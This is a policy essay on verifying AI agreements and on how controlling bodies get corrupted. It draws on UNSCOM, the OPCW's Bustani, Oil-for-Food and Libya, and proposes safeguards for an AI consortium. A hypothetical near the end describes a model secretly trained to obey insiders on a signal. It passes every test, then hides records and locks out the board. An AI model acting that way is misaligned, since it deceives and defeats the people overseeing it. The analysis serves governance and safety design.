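Governments could reduce each other's fear of secret programmes by letting inspectors look everywhere, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state may arm and another monitors it. Inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, but the more they see, the more their government learns about how to attack or outbuild the inspected state. Beyond some level of access, that government would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

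A deal is possible only if inspectors can see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would use what they learn against the inspected state. Inspectors need more access if a state can build the weapon quickly, if the weapon would be decisive, or if it looks like civilian technology. If the inspected state keeps other secrets in the same places, it can safely allow less access.

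After the Gulf War of 1991, no level of inspection was both safe for Iraq and sufficient to verify its disarmament. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him and had placed CIA agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

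Governments may also oppose inspections to hide weakness. In the early 1930s, British officials opposed inspections of armies and air forces because inspectors would have found how few supplies Britain had, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Battleships were easier to limit because they took years to build and spies could count them from outside the shipyard. Satellites later let countries count each other's missile silos, which made the first agreement on long-range missiles possible in 1972.

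In negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspections on those terms. The final treaty let each side keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. A sensor at the Soviet factory showed whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

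Advanced AI has most of the features that make this problem worse. An inspector who could read everything in a data centre might find military plans and customers' data, and could copy the model itself. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. That helps if both sides trust the inspectorate, but Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors.

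### Detection and response have to be faster than breakout

Finding a violation is useful only if other states can still do something about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a verification system has to detect cheating early enough for states to stop it before it changes the balance of power. As a formula, a safe agreement requires

detection time + response time < breakout time.

The response time includes confirming the evidence and agreeing on what to do, as well as doing it.

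Suppose a state plans to train a banned AI model in secret. The numbers here are invented. The state needs 6 months to gather chips and 18 months to train the model, so the project takes 24 months. On average, other states take 8 months to detect the project and another 6 to stop it, which leaves them 10 months to spare.

If better methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year, the estimate the MIRI team uses in its draft treaty on superintelligence, training time falls from 18 months to 6 for a project that starts a year later and to 2 for one that starts two years later. The last column assumes the chance of detection is the same in every month of the project.

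| Secret project starts | Breakout time | Time to spare | Chance of detection in time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | 10 months | 89% |
| In one year | 12 months | 2 months too late | 53% |
| In two years | 8 months | 6 months too late | 22% |

The agreement stops meeting the condition after about nine months. If progress cut the computing power needed by only a third each year, the agreement would meet the condition for two years.

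An agreement can fail this condition and still deter cheating for a while. In Gan's game, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time exceeds about 32%, so a state would still not cheat in the second row of the table, but would in the third. To make the agreement safe again after two years, its members would need to make chips scarce enough that gathering them took 12 months, or cut detection and response to less than 8 months in total.

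A response time of six months is also optimistic. The Soviet germ programme continued for about three years after Pasechnik defected. The United States accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty five years before leaving it, and leaving did not remove the Russian missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process.

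Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful result for one special case. If inspectors could detect every violation immediately without learning anything else, a deal would be worthwhile however slowly the other state responded to a violation. Without a deal, the rival would arm just as quickly and the response would be just as slow, so the deal leaves nobody worse off. But this assumes that the deal does not slow the response, and a state that has closed its laboratories and lost its experts will need longer to catch up than one that never stopped.

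### What this demands of a treaty, a consortium and an alliance

A treaty is the hardest arrangement to enforce, because inspectors have to find a hidden project among many permitted ones, and rival governments then have to agree on a response. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a limit on computing power keeps competitors close in capability, so several states might be just short of the banned technology and able to develop it quickly if they broke the ban.

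A consortium would make violations faster to detect, because any large training project it had not approved would be a violation, like an unauthorised uranium mine under the 1946 plan. It would be harder to deal with a host country that seized the consortium's own data centre. The other members would know almost immediately, but if a finished model was there, the host would have its capabilities almost at once, so the other members' response would have to be in place already.

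An alliance can respond fastest because its strongest member keeps the capability and does not have to rebuild it. It can also watch its rival with satellites and spies without the rival's permission. But the rival has promised nothing, so the alliance has to stay far enough ahead to notice a sudden advance and counter it, which gives it a reason to keep developing the technology rather than renounce it.

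### Chips, new tools and shared fear

Optimists reply that AI is easier to control than biology because inspectors can track scarce chips, as the MIRI draft proposes. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Google has already patented a way to identify individual chips. In this respect, a large AI project is more like a battleship than a germ laboratory. But this may not last, because the computing power needed for a given AI task is falling. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for image recognition has halved every six months, even faster than in the example above.

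New verification tools could reduce how much inspectors learn. Cryptography might let a state prove that its chips had stayed within a limit without revealing what they had computed, much as the sensor at the missile factory protected the permitted designs. Chips might also block large training runs until several governments had approved them. But each government would have to study these devices closely enough to trust them, and could use that knowledge to sabotage or evade them. The tools would help more with detecting violations than with responding to them, since governments would still need to act on what they found.

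The third reason for hope is that rivals may come to fear the technology itself more than they fear each other. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Italy called for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems (Clarke 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Later that month, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that research. These are signs of concern among people who know the technology, but neither group can commit a government.

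If leaders believed that superintelligence would escape anyone's control, they would not see it as a useful weapon, and the lack of a substitute would matter much less. This is the best reason to think AI could be an exception to the historical pattern. But the Soviet Union made germ weapons despite the danger of an epidemic, and a government that thinks its own scientists can control a superintelligence will still want one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits to be easiest to agree on before any country gets far ahead, because the country in the lead will be reluctant to give up its advantage.

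## How could a controlling body be corrupted or exceed its powers?

A body strong enough to enforce a renunciation is also a target for corruption. A member can use it as cover for spying or force out an official it dislikes. Companies and governments can bribe its staff. The body can overreach by going beyond the purpose or powers its members gave it. A government or the body's own leaders can also seize the technology it holds. There are well-documented cases of the first four dangers. The fifth needs an invented example because nobody has yet built an AI consortium that anyone could seize.

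### American spying through the UN inspectorate in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on experts and equipment lent by governments. It eventually monitored more than 300 sites with cameras. At first inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays.

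The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, according to *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999). They hid antennas in some of the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages travel in narrow beams that are hard to pick up from aircraft or satellites. The messages were useful to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons.

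UNSCOM's leaders had already agreed to a separate American eavesdropping operation to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. American officials wanted a second channel because they did not want to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. Gellman reports that the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about it, but not the chairman, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The officials knew that discovery could discredit arms inspections, but they thought discovery was unlikely. But UNSCOM's own technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN offices.

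Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. But the US government, which had flatly denied such spying in January 1999, declined to repeat that denial when Gellman asked.

Countries other than the United States also misused UNSCOM. In Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, Butler says he knew that members of his staff from those countries were passing reports to their own governments. He denies that the Americans co-opted him and says he cut back the use of national intelligence to protect UNSCOM's independence.

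It is hard to tell how much the spying reduced Iraq's cooperation. Iraq had hidden weapons and lied about them from the start. It also stopped inspections in August 1998 and camera monitoring in October, months before newspapers reported the spying. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes press reports that the eavesdropping UNSCOM knew about had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes that December. A government that expects inspections to help an enemy choose bombing targets has a reason to refuse them even if it has no weapons left to hide.

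The damage to UNSCOM's standing is clearer. Arms Control Today judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" its credibility, and Russia wanted to abolish it. The Security Council replaced it in December 1999, but Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel had concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. UNSCOM had therefore done most of its job, but by the end few governments trusted it enough to treat its findings as conclusive.

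The panel advised the UN to use its own employees as inspectors wherever it could. This would help, although an employee can still be loyal to a government. The instruments used to inspect AI data centres could also be misused, since a device that measures how much computing a chip does could also record what it computes.

### The removal of José Bustani

In 1997, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Its members renewed his term by acclamation in May 2000, a year early. Less than two years later, the United States, which paid 22% of its budget, asked him to resign.

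The American complaints were about management. Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, accused Bustani of overspending, withholding financial information and ignoring the members' Executive Council. The organisation was short of money. Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, reports that the US State Department said it was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections for the year. Bustani blamed members for underfunding the organisation and said the external auditor had found nothing wrong with the accounts.

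Bustani thought his real offence was treating powerful members like any others. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said that one member had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. He had also encouraged Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have let his inspectors into the country. The Sun Journal reported in 2005 that Britain helped to remove him two weeks after agreeing to join an eventual American attack on Iraq. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Iraq was the main reason for his removal.

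The United States first tried to remove Bustani on March 21, 2002, and failed. Seventeen members of the Executive Council supported a motion of no confidence, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion needed two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. The United States then called a special conference of the whole membership, which required only two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. On April 22 the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 votes were 87% of those cast but came from only a third of the organisation's 145 members. Under the council's rule, dismissal would have required 97 votes.

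An official at the organisation told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani put the unpaid sum at 6 million euros, or about 42,000 euros for each of the other 144 members. Together they could easily have paid it, but each had more to lose by opposing the United States than by abstaining.

The pressure may have affected Bustani's conduct before the vote. On April 5 he told foreign ministers that a few large contributors should not control an international official. On the same day, according to Mahley, he privately offered to replace his Australian deputy with an American chosen by the US government. The United States refused.

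Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 its *Judgment No. 2232* found the dismissal unlawful. The judges called the reasons for it "extremely vague" and wrote that letting members dismiss an official at will would expose all such officials to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal during a term, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

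Bustani received 50,000 euros in damages and his lost pay up to May 2005. He had not asked for his job back. By the time he won, the organisation had a new head and the United States had invaded Iraq. The organisation had to pay the compensation, so the ruling cost the United States very little.

The MIRI draft treaty on superintelligence has a similar weakness, because the American and Chinese governments could jointly recall the head of its technical body. The need for agreement protects an official who offends only one government, but not one who tells both something unwelcome.

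### Bribery in the Oil-for-Food Programme

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations stopped nearly all trade with it. From December 1996 the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil again, provided the money went into an account that the UN controlled and used to pay for food, medicine and other approved goods. But Iraq chose the companies that bought its oil and supplied the goods, and it used that power to demand secret payments.

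The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, traced $1.8 billion of these payments. The figures below come from its 2005 report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime*.

| Payment to Iraq | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Oil surcharge | Buyers paid an extra 10 to 30 cents a barrel, mostly into Iraqi-controlled accounts in Jordan and Lebanon | $229 million |
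| Transport fee | Suppliers paid far more than it cost to move their goods inland from the port | $530 million |
| "After-sales service" fee | Suppliers returned about 10% of a contract's value, usually for no service | $1.02 billion |

A supplier could recover the fee by raising its price. If its goods were worth $1 million, it could bill the UN account $1.1 million and send the extra $100,000 to Iraq. Money meant for Iraqi civilians therefore went to the government the sanctions were supposed to weaken. The inquiry found illicit payments on the contracts of 139 oil buyers and 2,253 suppliers, though some companies may not have known what their agents were doing.

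Iraq also used oil to buy political support. It favoured companies from countries that might vote to ease the sanctions, and Russian companies received almost a third of the oil. It gave foreign politicians and campaigners who opposed sanctions rights to buy oil. They could sell these rights at a profit through little-known companies, so the UN could not tell from a contract who was benefiting.

UN staff took money too. The inquiry accused Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, of accepting more than $140,000 from an oil dealer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-U.N. Officials Accused of Graft*. Sevan denied it and never stood trial. Alexander Yakovlev, a UN purchasing officer, took nearly $1 million from contractors on other programmes. He pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering, CBS News reported. An inspector employed by a UN contractor took bribes to let a tanker load extra oil,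 which it did twice before its captain alerted the authorities.

Iraq made far more by smuggling oil outside the programme, and the Security Council knew about the smuggling but did nothing. Volcker told a US Senate committee in *Briefing by Paul A. Volcker* (2005) that this trade, mainly with Jordan, Turkey and Syria, came to more than $8 billion.

Paul Volcker, who led the inquiry into corruption in the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, still thought the programme had some success in feeding Iraqis and keeping weapons of mass destruction from Saddam Hussein. The secret payments came to about 2% of the trade that passed through it, and a sanctions programme can survive losses of that size. An inspectorate for superintelligence would have a much smaller margin for error, because one bribed inspector might defeat the ban by ignoring one data centre.

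### From protecting civilians to toppling a government in Libya

On March 17, 2011, as Libyan government forces advanced on rebel-held Benghazi, the Security Council authorised UN members to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten council members voted in favour, while Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. Western air strikes began two days later, and NATO took command at the end of the month.

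NATO flew about 9,700 strike missions over seven months. The rebels took the capital, Tripoli, in August. On October 20 NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, out of the city of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him. NATO ended the operation on October 31.

Defenders of the campaign point to its broad mandate. Governments that wanted to exclude attacks on Gaddafi's army could have insisted on narrower wording, and Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution. Civilians were in danger while government forces were shelling cities such as Misrata. In April NATO set three conditions for stopping: an end to attacks on civilians, the return of government troops to their bases, and access for humanitarian aid. Gaddafi did not meet them. A UN inquiry later described the bombing as highly precise, although it confirmed that NATO had killed 60 civilians in the incidents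 it investigated.

Critics reply that the aim changed. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to keep operating while he was in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire that Gaddafi said he accepted. The rebels rejected it because it did not require him to step down, and the bombing continued. France dropped weapons to the rebels and Qatar sent them arms and advisers, despite a UN arms embargo. NATO was still attacking in the autumn, when the rebels were besieging Sirte and government troops no longer threatened Benghazi. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that a limited mission to protect civilians had drifted into one to change the government.

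The defenders have a reasonable case about the resolution's wording, but the critics are more convincing about its purpose. "All necessary measures" was broad enough for NATO to adopt a new aim without clearly breaching the resolution. NATO's need for consensus did not prevent this, because only eight of its 28 members flew strike missions and the others let them continue.

Libya promised in 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. North Korea's government said in 2011 that this bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. North Korea already had nuclear weapons and other reasons to keep them. But governments now have good reason to ask whether those who want them to renounce a weapon might later overthrow them.

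### Seizure of an AI consortium

Suppose MacAskill's AGI consortium, with half its computing power in the United States, trains a model that can do AI research without human help. Six of the nine founding countries agree to unlock it for testing, so the chips at an American site hold a usable copy. The US president announces that foreign spies are about to steal the model and sends troops to protect it. The troops cut the connections to the other founders' kill switches, and engineers copy the model. All this could take less than a day.

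Any six of the other eight founders could respond by combining their keys, unlocking their own copy of the model and running it on the other half of the chips. They would then have the same model and about as much computing power as the United States. But they would have to act quickly, because the model would be increasing American capabilities, and nobody knows how fast. If it doubled them every month, six months of negotiations among the allies would give the United States a 64-fold lead. If it doubled them once a year, the lead would be only about 1.4-fold.

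The project's leaders could keep control more quietly. Suppose the director and a few senior engineers train the model to obey them whenever it receives a secret signal. It behaves normally in every test, so the members approve it and let it take over more of the project's research and security. The board increasingly relies on it for information about the project. When the board tries to replace the director, the model hides records and locks out the new management. The members may not realise that anything is wrong until this point, because no troops have arrived at a data centre.

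Forethought's draft treaty calls for limits on the model's instructions to prevent loyalty to any one country or person. The rule is sensible, but members would need a way to check that the model followed it.

Seizure differs in kind from the other four failures because outsiders may be unable to reverse it. In the earlier cases, outsiders could not undo all the harm, especially in Libya, but they had enough power to correct the institution. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM, a tribunal ruled for Bustani, prosecutors convicted Yakovlev, and NATO's members could have stopped supplying aircraft. A ruler with a superintelligence might be able to ignore courts, stop rivals from building their own and defeat any army, which could make Caplan's lasting world tyranny possible.

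Slow progress in AI or a need for foreign chips may not weaken whoever seizes control, so the safeguards have to work before a seizure or in its first days.

### What each safeguard would do

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses best | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed facilities | Seizure by a host country | Infiltration and bribery |
| Split keys | Seizure of a locked model | Pressure on key holders |
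| Expiry dates | Overreach | Pressure on officials, early seizure |
| Outside audit | Bribery, secret control by leaders | Infiltration |
| Rights of exit | Overreach | Pressure by large contributors |
| Separating developers from commanders | Seizure by project leaders | Seizure by armed forces |

If the facilities were dispersed among member countries, a host that seized its share would still leave the others with some of the chips. The 1946 plan intended to disperse atomic plants for the same reason. Dispersal would not stop leaders who could control every site remotely, and more sites would give spies more chances to steal the model. If each site had an independent 3% chance a year of leaking a copy, the yearly chance of at least one leak would rise from 3% with one site to 24% with nine.

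Split keys would stop a host from using a locked model, though not one already running. They would also make a campaign like the one against Bustani harder to win. A government that wanted to avoid a quarrel could abstain in that vote, which helped the Americans, but a key holder who does nothing keeps the model locked. However, each key holder would become a target for threats and bribes.

Expiry dates limit overreach only if someone other than the people running the operation must approve the renewal. NATO authorised its Libyan operation for 90 days at a time and renewed it twice, while the Security Council's mandate had no end date. If the Council had needed to renew the mandate after 90 days, Russia or China could have stopped the campaign with a veto, but either could have done so while Gaddafi's army was still shelling civilians.

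A fixed term gives officials some independence, as the ILO Administrative Tribunal recognised. Making the term renewable weakens that independence, because an official who wants another four years has a reason to please the members. A single, longer term without renewal would be better. An expiry date on the agreement itself could encourage a host that expected to lose power in the next agreement to seize the project before then.

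Outside auditors are the best protection against bribery. Volcker recommended an independent oversight board for the UN with its own staff. A US government audit, GAO's *United Nations* (2006), also called for stronger internal controls and oversight. But the Volcker inquiry got much of its evidence from Iraqi ministries after Saddam Hussein had fallen, and auditors of a working AI project could not expect that kind of help.

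*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests controls for a project run by the US government, and these would also suit a consortium. Technical staff would report to the board, internal auditors and a separate risk team at fixed intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Sending the same report to all three would make it harder for a director to suppress. An employee who disagreed with the leadership could stay anonymous while a representative argued the case, and the project would have to resolve the dispute rather than just record it. The board could block the training of a new model. The project would also have a plan for dealing with an attempt by insiders to take power.

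These controls would make a secret conspiracy harder, because more people would have to join it or fail to notice it. They might not detect a well-hidden loyalty in the model. To look for one, auditors would need access to the training data and perhaps the weights, which would make them as useful to a spy agency as UNSCOM's technicians were. A consortium could reduce this risk by employing its own auditors and having specialists from several countries take the auditors' equipment apart.

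A right of exit lets members stop supporting a body that has exceeded its powers, and it has most effect when the body needs what they supply. Norway withdrew its fighter jets from the Libyan campaign at the start of August 2011, and NATO carried on without them. The United States could threaten the chemical weapons inspectorate far more effectively because it paid 22% of the budget. The right to leave therefore gives the most influence to members that are already powerful. In an AI consortium, the cautious members might leave first, which would make it easier for the rest to build a weapon. A departing member should also have to leave the consortium's model behind, or it could easily quit and use the model to build a weapon of its own.

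If developers were separated from commanders, the people who train a model could not order an attack, and the generals could not change the model. A director who wanted to rule by force would then need military accomplices. Such separation can fail, as when information gathered with UNSCOM's help reportedly reached the people planning air strikes.

A project with no forces of its own could not defend its data centres from the host country's army. Keeping the project separate from the armed forces would also offer little protection if the armed forces ran on the project's model. Someone who had secretly trained the model to obey them would control the weapons too, regardless of who was formally in command. Armed forces could reduce this danger by using systems from different developers and keeping enough human soldiers and technicians to refuse an unlawful order.

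### When friction protects a captured body

Rules that make a body hard to misuse can also make it hard to repair. If major decisions need the votes of six of nine founders, a faction must control six to have a weapon built, but only four to block a reform. If the faction has an independent 20% chance of controlling each founder, it is about 28 times more likely to control at least four (8.6%) than at least six (0.3%). Such a body would be much more likely to be unable to remove a bad director than to vote for a weapon.

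During the Oil-for-Food Programme, a committee with one representative from each member of the Security Council supervised the sanctions on Iraq. It worked by consensus, so any government could block a response to abuses. Russian and French companies profited from trade with Iraq, and the United States did not want to punish its allies Jordan and Turkey for buying smuggled oil. A U.S. House of Representatives (2005) hearing examined how divisions like these had let Saddam Hussein take billions of dollars.

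The need for consensus protected corruption when the committee had to agree to stop it, but it also helped to end the oil surcharges, because Iraq needed the committee to approve its oil prices. The United States and Britain refused to approve the prices in advance and insisted on setting them after the tankers had loaded. This left buyers less margin to cover a secret payment, demand fell, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in the autumn of 2002.

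The Libyan mandate shows the same effect in a military operation. Russia and China thought NATO had exceeded the mandate, but they could not withdraw it without a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The rule allowing a few members to stop an operation would have helped. It would also help with a captured AI project, as long as stopping the project froze the model and the director's access to it until the members had chosen new leaders.

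Protecting officials from dismissal creates a similar difficulty, because the protection that Bustani needed would also have helped Sevan. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that the UN Secretary-General and his deputy had failed to supervise Sevan properly. The tribunal's answer, a hearing before an independent body, is fair to both kinds of official but slow. The tribunal took a year to decide Bustani's case, which is too long if a director may be taking control of a superintelligence.

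A consortium could let three members suspend the director immediately and require an independent panel to rule within, say, 30 days. During the suspension, the deputy could tighten limits on the model but not loosen them. A member that only wanted to slow the project could make false accusations, so the panel should be able to take away its right to suspend officials if it does so repeatedly. The auditors should keep their access throughout without a vote, because the members with the most to hide would be the most likely to vote against them.
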